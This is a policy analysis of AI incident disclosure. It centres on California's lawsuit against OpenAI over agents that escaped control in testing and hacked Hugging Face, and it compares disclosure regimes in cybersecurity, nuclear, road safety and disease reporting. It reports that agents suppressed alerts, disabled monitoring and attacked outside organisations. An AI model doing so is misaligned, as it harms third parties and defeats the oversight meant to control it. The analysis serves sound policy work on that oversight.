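In California's lawsuit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the state's law on unfair business practices by misleading the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that its testing is a *public nuisance*, meaning that it interferes with rights shared by many people. The suit does not rely on SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. The state would have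 to prove 200 violations against each to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. OpenAI faces a larger threat from Bonta's request that a court order it to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. SB 53 had been in force for more than ten months by then, but it does not require companies to report most escapes that injure nobody. Bonta made the figure available to everyone else by including it in a public complaint.

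Bonta still considers OpenAI's answers inadequate. He accuses the company of "stonewalling" and says it responded to his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. No court has ruled on these allegations.

Publicity may also have helped other facts come out. On September 29 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not monitoring its tests properly, and that executives had said the tests must go ahead. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced the newspaper's summary. A short filing with Cal OES would not have had to mention the warnings. But staff who talk to outsiders still take a risk. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three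 safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information.

### What the statement caused

Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because states were already pursuing OpenAI over its chatbot before the break-in. Florida sued the company in early June over ChatGPT's risks to children, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported on June 13 that several other states had sent it a subpoena about the safety of its users. More incidents came to light between July and November, so the later responses have several possible causes.

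| What followed | Link to the July statement | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Republican attorneys general's letter | Came within two weeks and concerned the break-in | Existing concern about OpenAI; Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes in between |
| Alabama's subpoena | Concerned the break-in | Same as above |
| Pause in work on Astra | Followed the break-in | OpenAI knew about the break-in and Astra's hacking ability without any publicity |
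| Request to strengthen SB 53 | Came a month later and matched the break-in closely | Commercial advantage; the wish to look responsible |
| California's investigation and lawsuit | The complaint centres on the break-in | Later incidents; OpenAI's answers to investigators |

The causal link is strongest for Alabama. A report filed in California could have reached Bonta through Cal OES, but California's list of recipients does not include Alabama's attorney general. Alabama Attorney General (2026) tied the subpoena directly to the Hugging Face hack and is investigating whether OpenAI broke Alabama's consumer protection laws. Without publication, that office would have had little chance of learning there was anything to investigate.

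Hugging Face also deserves some credit. It had announced the break-in first, and investigators might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. This conflicts with OpenAI's July claim that it found the activity itself. Outsiders can notice the discrepancy only because both accounts are public.

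The response fits the theory of focusing events fairly well. Parts of the bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed two years earlier were a ready proposal, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that his September order revived them amid alarm over the incidents. The break-in has clearly changed the political agenda, but by early December California had not amended SB 53 and Congress had not passed an equivalent law.

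People also disagreed about what kind of event it was, which fits Birkland's argument that large events become symbols that each group interprets in the way that best serves its aims. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem and later as a case of misalignment. Alabama's attorney general called it an "AI lab leak". Bonta rejected talk of "rogue" AI and called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The choice of words affects who gets blamed. DeLeo and colleagues note that an event looks more like bad luck than a failure when people consider it unforeseeable.

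### The penalty for being open

California's suit against OpenAI may discourage other companies from disclosing incidents. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes, but the suit names only OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson said the state appeared to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

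Bonta also used OpenAI's own publications against it. Boone reports that Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that agents working inside it could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research from a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers could use both findings to improve their monitoring. But a lawyer at one of those developers might now advise against publishing anything similar, and a company that never looks for such problems would have nothing to disclose.

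OpenAI is an imperfect example of a company punished for being candid, though. Its models carried out an unusually serious attack, the victim had already made the attack public, and the company had left more than 50 losses of control out of its public disclosures. Much of the complaint is about OpenAI's earlier assurances that its tests were safe and its alleged failure to tell investigators enough. Companies might respond to such a case by disclosing more, but they might also just make fewer promises about safety.

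A law requiring every developer to publish its incidents would reduce this penalty, because a company would have to break the law to gain by staying silent. But a developer with good monitoring would still find and disclose more incidents than a careless one, and could look more dangerous as a result.

### Helping attackers

Publishing a security flaw can tell criminals how to exploit it. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) used records from 11 million computers to study attacks on flaws that were not yet public. After a flaw was disclosed, the number of attacks using it rose by up to 100,000 times. But attackers had already been exploiting these flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, while secrecy left the victims unaware of the danger.

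This is a good reason to withhold the technical details of an unfixed vulnerability, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that a model escaped, the name of the organisation it attacked or advice on whether customers should change their passwords. Hugging Face gave its users this kind of warning in its July notice, weeks before OpenAI published its full technical report.

AI may make even a vague notice more dangerous, because attackers who know which software is affected can use a capable model to search for the flaw. An authority would have to judge whether naming the software would help the organisations using it more than it would help attackers. Sometimes it could warn those organisations privately a few days before publishing the notice.

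### Rules written in alarm

A frightened legislature can also pass a bad law. The attacks of September 11, 2001 led to much stricter airport security. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon (2007) found that new baggage screening reduced the number of US air passengers by about 6%. Some travellers drove instead, which is more dangerous per kilometre, and the researchers estimated that this caused more than 100 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2002.

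Some of the responses to the Hugging Face break-in carry similar risks. The 15 attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could show it could run them in a controlled and responsible way. A short pause to secure the tests seems sensible. But if OpenAI could not satisfy the states and released models anyway, it would know less about what those models could do. Some technology companies had a different worry, that open-weight models would be banned even though the models that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI and nobody could download the one mainly responsible.

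OpenAI's proposal could burden its competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the technology executive Darren Kimura warning that smaller companies may not have the resources to meet the new requirements. The wording also seems tailored to the July break-in. It would cover a model that breaks into another company and exposes its confidential data, but not the takeover of the German wiki.

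## Can reports be published later or in summary without discouraging them?

Lawmakers have options between publishing an incident report immediately and keeping it secret forever. They can delay publication, allow narrow exceptions, publish a short notice, black out passages or release only totals. Other fields already use all five methods.

| System | What the public does not see | For how long | Who knows in the meantime |
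|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws found by researchers | The flaw and how to exploit it | Commonly 90 days | The software's makers and sometimes large users |
| Cyberattacks on companies listed in the US | The whole incident, if the Attorney General agrees | Up to 120 days | The company, the Justice Department and the SEC |
| Events at US nuclear plants | Security details | Indefinitely | The nuclear regulator |
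| US crashes involving automated driving | Passages the company claims as confidential business information | Indefinitely | The road-safety regulator |
| Telecoms outages in the EU | The names of companies and countries | Indefinitely | National regulators |

### A fixed delay

Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software usually tell its maker privately and agree on a date to publish it, a practice called *coordinated disclosure*. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days and then publishes even if no fix is ready. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details so that users can install the update.

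Makers mostly meet this deadline. By Project Zero's own count, they had fixed about 96% of its reported flaws in time by mid-2019, and the average repair time fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021.

But these figures measure how quickly companies repair flaws, and they are weak evidence of whether a delay encourages companies to report. An outside researcher finds the flaw and sets the date, so the maker can't prevent publication by staying quiet. An AI developer often discovers an incident itself and could avoid the deadline by not filing a report. A delay would spare it from press coverage while its engineers were still working out what had happened. It would help less if the company feared lawsuits, because plaintiffs could wait 90 days.

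In 2025, Project Zero began announcing each report within about a week, disclosing the maker, product and deadline but nothing about the flaw. An AI authority could similarly announce that it had received a report and when it would publish it. Outsiders could then tell if the authority missed that date.

### What an early leak cost PHP

In October 2026, news of two security flaws in PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites, came out two days early. The flaws could let an attacker take over a server without a password. Most of these dates come from the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

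- **2024.** A PHP developer finds the first signs of one of the flaws. Nobody knows a way to exploit it, and the security team cannot agree on a fix.
- **August 11, 2026.** A researcher at the security firm Calif reports a working attack. OpenAI reports the same underlying problem that day.
- **October 17.** Someone makes the first known attempts to exploit the flaws, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.
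- **October 20.** The flaws' reference numbers begin circulating online, two days before the planned release. Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake.
- **October 21.** The PHP project releases the fixes a day early, 71 days after Calif's report.

Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the foundation could not release the fixes as soon as the news leaked because it was still packaging them. Calif deleted its video, but copies spread and helped people develop attacks faster. According to the foundation, the security company Chainguard gave its own users the fix early on October 21, before the agreed time. Attackers could then study the fix to work out the flaw while everyone else was still waiting for the fix. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day.

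Observers disagreed about how badly the process had failed. On the day of the release, Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, wrote that it had broken down "at the moment of truth". Nine days later, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, concluded that the flaws had largely stayed secret and that the expected mass hacking had not happened. Whittaker also thought luck had played a part, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

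The attacks on October 17 came three days before the leak, so the leak cannot have caused them. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Even perfect secrecy would not have protected everyone. Greig cites an estimate from Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a fix.

The worst delay came before anyone had set a publication date. Work on the flaw that developers first noticed in 2024 stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation called "a structural failure". The flaw became the top priority only when Calif showed that the attack worked. A confidential AI incident report with no publication date could go unaddressed in the same way.

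Many organisations had to know about the PHP flaws in advance so that they could prepare, and any of them could have leaked the information. An AI authority that delays publication should therefore write a short public notice on the day it receives a report, ready to release if the news gets out. Many AI incident reports would be less dangerous if leaked than the PHP flaws. For example, an account of a model filling a wiki with messages might embarrass its developer, but it would not help anyone break into a server.

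### Prompt publication with a narrow exception

The SEC's rule on cyberattacks makes publication the default. A company can delay only if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last 30 days and be extended by another 30, then by a further 60 in extraordinary circumstances. Companies may also leave out technical details that would hamper their response to the attack.

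AT&T used this exception in 2024, after thieves copied the call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department twice approved a delay, and the company disclosed the theft 84 days after learning of it.

It is hard to tell how well companies comply, because the four business days begin only when a company decides that an attack is material. The rule forbids unreasonable delay in making that decision, but outsiders rarely know when the company had enough information to make it. Still, publicity has not stopped companies from reporting. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to stop using the mandatory heading for attacks they had not judged material, so some had evidently disclosed more than they had to.

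SB 53, by contrast, automatically keeps every incident report confidential forever. If California copied the SEC's approach, a developer would have to persuade an official that a particular report was dangerous to publish, and even then the secrecy would expire. Developers would probably dislike this more than a fixed delay, since most reports would become public within days.

### Short notices first

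Operators of US nuclear plants must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one, four or eight hours of a reportable event, depending on its type. The commission normally puts a notice of a few paragraphs on its website by the next working day, naming the plant and describing what happened. For many events, the operator must also send a fuller written report within 60 days, and the commission publishes that too. It withholds details that could help someone attack a plant.

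Operators can retract a notice if they later find that the rules did not require them to report the event. The commission publishes the retraction alongside the original. This makes early reporting less risky, because a company that was too cautious can correct the record. However, a newspaper may not cover the correction.

The commission also has full-time inspectors at each operating plant, who can notice events that the operator has not reported. Their presence probably makes operators more willing to comply, but the system's record therefore cannot show how companies would behave without inspectors on site, and no AI authority has inspectors in a developer's offices.

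A similar notice about an AI incident could give the developer's name, the date, the kind of system affected and whether the danger had passed. In July 2026, Hugging Face published about this much detail on an attack without revealing how to repeat it.

### Publication with passages removed

The US road-safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving since 2021, and it publishes the reports as spreadsheets. The spreadsheets show which company was involved, roughly when and where the crash happened, and how badly people were hurt. But a company can ask the regulator to withhold the software version and the written description of the crash as confidential business information.

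In 2025 Waymo let the public read its descriptions of crashes, while Tesla had the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes blacked out. Readers could count Tesla's crashes but often couldn't tell whether its car had caused the crash or had been hit from behind. If developers decide which passages of an AI incident report to black out, they will probably remove the explanation of what went wrong, which other developers need most.

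Companies that can ask for redactions have not always been candid either. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car threw her into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the regulator. It later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. In August 2025 the regulator opened an inquiry into Tesla for reporting many crashes months late, which Tesla blamed on a problem with its data collection.

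Both companies' failures became known partly because a crash leaves evidence outside the report, such as video, injured people and police records. An AI incident on a developer's own network may leave no evidence that outsiders can check.

### Yearly totals

For more than a decade, European telecoms companies reported major outages to national regulators, which sent summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA published yearly totals without naming companies or countries. The 2021 totals covered 168 incidents, about 59% of them caused by system failures such as faulty hardware and software.

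Regulators can use figures like these to see which causes deserve attention. But the figures came out months after the year ended, and nobody could use them to tell whether a particular network was unreliable. They also don't show how many outages companies failed to report.

The yearly summaries that California, New York and Illinois require are closest to this model. Legislators may get somewhat more information, because the state can send them individual reports, but CalMatters (2025) noted that officials may redact those copies too.

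### Why anonymity is hard with few developers

Removing names protects NASA's pilots because so many people send in reports, but only a few companies could have filed an AI incident report. The number that the state AI laws cover is uncertain, but suppose it is eight. If California's yearly summary mentions a single incident, a reader who knows nothing else has a one in eight chance of guessing the company. Each extra fact improves the odds, as in this invented example:

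| What the reader knows | Companies that still fit | Chance of guessing correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One company reported one incident | 8 | 12.5% |
| The model was taking a hacking test, and only three companies run such tests | 3 | 33% |
| Two of those three say they reported nothing | 1 | 100% |

The last step in identifying the company that reported does not depend on anything the state publishes. Companies with nothing to report have a good reason to say so, and each denial leaves fewer candidates. Competitors can also learn more from a total than the public can. If the total is one, the company that filed knows that the other seven filed nothing.

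Three state summaries make this worse. Once the New York and Illinois laws take effect, a developer must report the same incident to all three states, and each state may describe it in its own summary. If California's summary gives the type of incident and New York's gives the month, a reader can combine the two.

Statistical offices often leave out small numbers. The US agency that runs Medicare, for instance, does not allow publication of patient counts from 1 to 10. If Cal OES followed that rule, it might have to leave every category blank for years. It could instead combine several years of reports, but by then the lessons would be old. The larger total also might not protect a company that accounted for most of it.

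An anonymous summary may therefore give the developer very little protection and the public almost no useful information. The nuclear commission avoids the problem by naming the plant. If legislators required AI developers to be named too, they could reduce the companies' fear of reporting by, for example, barring regulators from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it.

### When less publication tells the public more

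Publishing only some reports could inform the public better than publishing all of them, if it leads companies to report many more incidents. Suppose that *N* reportable incidents happen in a year, companies report a share *r* of them, and officials publish a share *p* of the reports. The public then learns of *N* × *r* × *p* incidents from the published reports.

The figures in this table are invented, with *N* set at 100. For the yearly summary, *p* is the share of reports it describes in enough detail to be useful.

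| Design | Share reported (*r*) | Share published (*p*) | Events the regulator learns of | Events the public learns of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | 30% | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| 90-day delay, with some reports withheld | 60% | 90% | 60 | 54 |
| Yearly summary | 75% | 20% | 75 | 15 |
| Full confidentiality | 80% | 0% | 80 | 0 |

The delayed design beats immediate publication if companies report more than 33% of events (30% divided by 0.9), so reporting would need to rise by only about a ninth. The yearly summary cannot match immediate publication, because companies would have to report 150% of events. Under full confidentiality, the public learns nothing however many reports the regulator receives.

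If events are spread evenly over the year, about a quarter of the delayed reports will still be secret on December 31, so the public will know of about 41 events by then, not 54. Delayed publication would need a reporting rate of 44% to reveal more events than immediate publication within the same year.

Nobody knows how much publication would reduce reporting by AI developers. The closest evidence is from Denmark, where flight reports fell by half after the regulator had to reveal them, but AI companies may respond quite differently from Danish pilots. If confidentiality doubled reporting by AI companies, officials would have to publish more than half of the reports for the public to learn more than under immediate publication. A yearly total would reveal far less than that.

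The formula also counts every event equally, although one break-in at a hospital matters more than 20 harmless escapes. Publicity seems to discourage reports of minor events more than reports of serious ones, judging by what American hospital executives told researchers. This favours different disclosure rules for the two. Suppose that 10 of the 100 events are serious and companies report 9 of them under any design. If every report becomes public, companies also report 18 of the 90 near misses. If near-miss reports are confidential, they report 54, and officials publish 27 of those without names.

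| | Serious events the public learns of | Near misses the public learns of | Total | Events the regulator learns of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 9 | 18 | 27 | 27 |
| Publish serious events, protect near misses | 9 | 27 | 36 | 63 |

These numbers are also invented, and the small number of developers would again be a problem when removing names from near misses. But the mixed design depends on a weaker assumption than full confidentiality does, because it requires only that secrecy increase reporting of events that hurt nobody.

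Publication may also reduce *N* itself. Injuries at American mines fell after their owners had to start telling investors about safety violations. If AI developers responded the same way, the public might hear of fewer incidents because fewer were happening.

### Wider reporting with lighter reports

Several organisations have proposed changes to the current laws, and most would affect how many incidents companies report more than how many the public hears about. In LawAI's July 2026 analysis, Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a report whenever an event would change what the government or the public understands about AI risks. Such events would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as hacking and biology, and failures of safety or security. Developers would have to report stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody had been hurt.

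To limit the burden of reporting, Arnold and Llerena would ask for little information about most events and require longer reports only for a narrower group of them. If a fast report would distract engineers from containing an incident, the developer could send a simple notice first and a fuller account later. Clear confidentiality rules would protect companies' intellectual property.

This wider test would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI's models showed advanced hacking ability and got past Hugging Face's security. It might also have covered the German wiki incident. More reports would make yearly totals more informative and could make individual companies harder to identify. But whether an incident counts as "unexpected" depends partly on what the developer expected, so a company that assumed its agents would try to escape might claim that it learned nothing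 new from an escape.

Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports to the government, so that nobody is punished for looking for problems. But they also want investigators to be able to demand more detail, and officials cannot question a company they can't identify. A separate body could hold the names and pass on questions, much as NASA's analysts telephone a pilot before removing the name, but officials might still guess which company it was.

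They favor publicity because outside experts, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors, asked many of the best questions about the Hugging Face break-in. But they would leave *p* to officials' discretion, and the FAA had the same discretion when it withheld its forecast of fifteen crashes. A fixed publication date would be a stronger safeguard.

### Independent investigations

GovAI would rely less on the developer's own account. Its September 2026 brief recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make agents easier to trace to their operators, plan repairs that someone would check, and share lessons across the industry.

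Officials could keep a developer's first report confidential and publish the findings of independent investigators instead, as the Institute of Medicine recommended for deaths in hospitals. The developer could then send a rough report early without worrying that the public would read its mistakes, and the public would get an account that somebody else had checked. The findings would take longer to publish, though, so people still in danger would need a separate warning.

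GovAI's proposal to share lessons would help rival developers that use the same faulty software, but not necessarily the public or the organisations that a model might attack next. The industry prefers a looser arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum describes information sharing with government as voluntary, often informal and "shaped by mutual agreement". Companies' existing promises to share information can be weak. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for AI safety, found that Google DeepMind promised only to "aim to share" information with authorities if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety.

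GovAI also wants to test *safe harbour* arrangements, in which an authority promises not to penalise companies for what they report early and honestly. A trial could measure how much this protection increases reporting by AI developers. But one authority's promise would not bind anyone else, so a safe harbour under SB 53 would not by itself have stopped Alabama's attorney general from issuing a subpoena or a private plaintiff from suing.

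### Sorting the reports

None of these designs works if officials can't tell which reports are urgent. In a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer and colleagues list how to sort reports by urgency among California's important early choices, along with which companies to cover. Covering more companies would make it easier to keep reports anonymous. If the law covered 40 companies instead of eight, a reader guessing at random which one filed a report would be right one time in 40 instead of one in eight.

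Officials could also use this sorting to decide when to publish each report. If an outside organisation is still in danger, officials should warn it immediately, even before they understand the cause. If a description would help attackers exploit an unrepaired flaw, officials could publish a short notice first and the details on a fixed date. Most other reports would need only a brief check for trade secrets and personal information before publication.

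To sort reports this way, Cal OES would need to know whether the developer had fixed the fault and who else might be exposed to it, but California's form has no question about either.

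## How do other fields turn confidential national notifications into public alerts?

The four AI incident laws require a company to tell a government, but none requires that government to tell the rest of the world. In other fields where a danger in one country can quickly reach another, governments have agreed on rules for sharing warnings internationally. They notify the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, of disease outbreaks and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of nuclear accidents, and these organisations then warn other governments. Notices about animal diseases go straight to the public.

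### How a disease outbreak becomes an international alert

The International Health Regulations (2005) bind almost every government in the world. Governments rewrote them after the SARS outbreak of 2003 and amended them again in 2024. The current text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), sets out these steps:

1. Local officials who find more illness or death than usual report it, and urgent cases go to the national government, which has 48 hours to assess them.
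2. The government asks four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?
3. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. It must always report smallpox, wild polio, SARS and new types of human flu.
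4. WHO also looks for outbreaks in the news and other unofficial sources. When it finds one, it asks the government concerned to verify it, and the government has 24 hours to reply with the information it has.
5. WHO shares information with other governments through a restricted website.
6. It may also publish a notice for the public.
7. For the gravest events, WHO's director-general can declare a *public health emergency of international concern*.

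The test in the second step covers events that have harmed few or no people so far. Under WHO's guidance on the first question, an event may be serious "even if no or very few human cases have yet been identified". An event with an unknown cause counts as unusual. By contrast, the EU AI Act and most of the American definition require actual harm.

The 24 hours start when the government finishes its assessment, so a slow assessment delays the notification. New York's AI law has a similar weakness, because its 72 hours can start when the developer itself determines that an incident occurred. The 48-hour limit on assessing urgent events partly fixes this problem for disease.

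A government can also choose not to report. WHO cannot force it to, and the Regulations set no penalty, according to Devex's *How should the world be warned of global health emergencies*. WHO therefore does a lot of searching itself. *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes software that collects information from online news, social media posts and official websites, which analysts then check for signs of an outbreak. The analysts can dismiss a possible outbreak, watch it for up to two weeks or ask for verification. WHO also has staff in 147 countries and territories who can ask local officials, and it can report on an event while it waits for the government's formal answer.

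WHO can also learn of an outbreak from other governments. A country that finds an infected traveller from abroad must, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours, so the country where the outbreak began may not be able to hide it for long.

### When WHO may share what a government has told it

Article 11 of the Regulations limits what WHO can do with a government's notification. Unless the government agrees otherwise, WHO may not make the information generally available to other countries until one of these conditions is met:

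- the director-general has declared an international emergency;
- WHO has confirmed that the disease has spread internationally;
- control measures are unlikely to work, or the country lacks the capacity to carry them out;
- the movement of people or goods requires international controls immediately.

WHO must consult the government before sharing the information, but once a condition is met it does not need the government's consent.

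WHO then posts the information on the Event Information Site, which only national contact offices, authorised WHO staff and some international organisations can open. For example, China confirmed the first human cases of H7N9 bird flu on March 31, 2013 and notified WHO the next day, and WHO posted the information within the day, according to *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)*. The median delay between China's later reports and WHO's postings was 1.6 days.

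The rule for telling the public is stricter. WHO may publish what a government reported only if it has shared the information with other countries, other information about the event is already public, and people need an authoritative account. So unless WHO declares an emergency or the government agrees, WHO can't be the first to make the event public.

WHO published 3,022 public notices, called Disease Outbreak News, between 1996 and 2022, according to *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally* (Lata, Saad Duque and colleagues, 2024). The paper explains that WHO also considers the likely public interest and whether the country needs international help when deciding whether to publish one. A notice may leave out some of what governments can read on the restricted site. WHO staff gather information from people working on the outbreak, including national authorities,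 which improves the notices but can delay them.

Disease Outbreak News notices are WHO's only official public record of past outbreaks, according to *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic*. Researchers can search them by place, date and disease. They will not be able to search California's yearly summary of AI incidents in a similar way, because it must be anonymous and aggregated.

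WHO's director-general makes the final decision on whether to declare an emergency, after consulting the country concerned and a committee of outside experts. If the director-general and the country cannot agree within 48 hours, the director-general can still declare one. This is WHO's clearest power to alert the public over a government's objection.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic tested every step. These dates come mainly from a log published by WHO (2020) and the 2021 report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released as evidence.

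- **December 31, 2019.** WHO's office in China finds a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO's software picks up an alert from ProMED, a public outbreak-reporting service. Taiwan's disease control agency contacts WHO after seeing media reports.
- **January 1 to 3, 2020.** WHO asks China for information, repeats the request and then formally asks for verification. On January 3, Chinese officials describe 44 cases.
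- **January 4.** WHO mentions the outbreak on Twitter.
- **January 5.** WHO posts details on its restricted site and publishes its first Disease Outbreak News notice.
- **January 13.** Thailand reports the first confirmed case outside China, in a traveller from Wuhan.
- **January 14.** WHO says that limited spread between people is possible. It also tweets that Chinese investigators have found "no clear evidence" of it.
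- **January 20.** Chinese experts confirm on television that the virus is spreading between people. WHO's first mission to Wuhan begins, five days after China agreed to it.
- **January 22 and 23.** WHO's emergency committee meets and splits evenly. China locks down Wuhan.
- **January 30.** The committee meets again and supports a declaration, and the director-general declares an emergency. Eighteen countries outside China have 98 cases between them.

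WHO learned of the outbreak through three routes on the first day, all of which began with public information rather than a confidential notification from the Chinese government.

China arguably already had a duty to notify. The event was unusual because the cause of the pneumonia was unknown, and laboratories had found signs of a new SARS-like coronavirus in patients' samples. A government that knew this would have struggled to answer no to all three other questions. But China could have argued in late December that it had few cases and no proof of spread between people.

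Article 11 delayed publication very little, because Wuhan's own notice and the press coverage had already made the outbreak public. WHO could therefore send detailed accounts to the public and other governments on the same day, one day after its tweet. If China had reported in confidence and nothing had leaked, WHO might have needed China's agreement to publish. The clearest evidence of international spread was the Thai case on January 13, eight days after WHO's first notice.

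Information about how the virus spread took much longer to come out. WHO could learn from news reports that people in Wuhan had pneumonia, but it depended heavily on Chinese investigators to learn whether patients were infecting one another. The Independent Panel thought WHO could have told countries to assume the virus was spreading between people, since respiratory viruses often do. WHO had recommended precautions for health workers but had otherwise waited for evidence.

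The Panel described "two worlds operating at very different speeds", one in which people share information about outbreaks online almost instantly and another in which officials work through the Regulations' confidentiality and verification requirements. The Panel recommended that WHO be able to publish information about possible pandemics immediately, without governments' approval, and send investigators at short notice.

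The emergency committee also had to recommend either an emergency or no emergency, with no warning level in between, and some members thought they had too little information for such a large step. An authority handling AI incidents could face the same difficulty if it could only stay silent or raise a full public alarm.

### What changed in September 2025

The 2024 amendments, which took effect on September 19, 2025, require governments to apply the four-question test to any cluster of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause. The Wuhan cases of December 2019 closely fit that description.

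Two other changes replace "may" with "should". A government that lacks the information to complete the test should now keep WHO informed anyway. If a country refuses WHO's offer to help assess an outbreak, WHO should now share what it knows with other countries when the risk is large enough. Neither change creates a firm duty, but both make it harder to justify withholding information.

The amendments also add a higher level of alarm, the *pandemic emergency*, for diseases that threaten to overwhelm health systems in several countries. Governments rejected a proposed lower level, an "early action alert" for events that were not yet emergencies, so the gap that troubled the committee in January 2020 remains.

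The limits in Article 11 also remain. The Panel had asked for WHO to have the power to publish without governments' approval, but governments did not grant it, even after a pandemic that killed millions of people. Eleven countries, including the United States, Canada and Germany, rejected the amendments before they took effect. Seven did so because they needed their parliaments' approval first. Others, including the United States, appear to have had political reasons, mainly worries about national sovereignty.

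### How governments share news of nuclear accidents

The Chernobyl nuclear reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on April 26, 1986. The rest of the world found out because a worker at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant, about 1,100 kilometres away, set off a radiation detector on the morning of April 28. Staff found radioactive material on his shoes and first suspected their own reactor, but other Swedish stations also reported high readings, and the wind had been blowing from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first denied any accident, then announced it that evening in a few sentences.

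Five months later, governments adopted a treaty on such accidents, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The country where the accident happens must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the agency, any country that may be affected.

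The Convention has different rules for the first notification of an accident and the details that follow. In the first notification, the notifying country reports what happened, when and where, and the IAEA must immediately pass this on to its member states and any other countries that may be affected. The notifying country must then send further information, such as the likely cause, the amount of radiation released and the weather forecast. It can provide these details in confidence, which restricts how others may use them.

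A similar rule for AI would let a developer keep its technical findings confidential while other countries learned that a model had escaped and where it had attacked. California's law instead exempts the whole report from public records requests, and Cal OES can decide not to pass on any of it.

Today, official contacts in each country use a restricted IAEA website to post notifications and ask for help. The Convention requires each country and the agency to have a contact available at all times, but it doesn't mention telling the public. After the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima plant, governments asked the IAEA to also give the public timely information. The agency still depends heavily on what the country concerned sends it.

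The public gets a simpler measure, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. It runs from 1 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below, and events with no safety significance get a 0. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents at level 7. The country where the event happened chooses the rating. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4 and took a month to raise it to 7.

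Most mishaps at reactors release no radiation and fall outside the Convention. For these, the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly wealthy countries, run a separate reporting system. Regulators report what went wrong and what they learned. Only participating countries can read the full reports, but the two agencies publish periodic summaries of the lessons. Governments thus require fast alerts for accidents that threaten other countries, but privately discuss events that mainly offer engineering lessons.

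Radiation detectors can reveal an accident that nobody reports. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance, at levels too low to endanger people's health there. No country said it was the source. A large group of scientists later traced it to the southern Urals in Russia, probably to the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. Other countries learned from independent detection that something had gone wrong and roughly where, but not how it had happened.

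### Animal diseases and the cost of telling the truth

Governments publish news of animal diseases much more readily. A country that confirms a listed disease such as foot-and-mouth must notify the World Organisation for Animal Health within 24 hours if, for example, the disease is new to the country or has returned after being eliminated. The organisation posts these notices on a public website, and the country sends regular updates until the outbreak ends.

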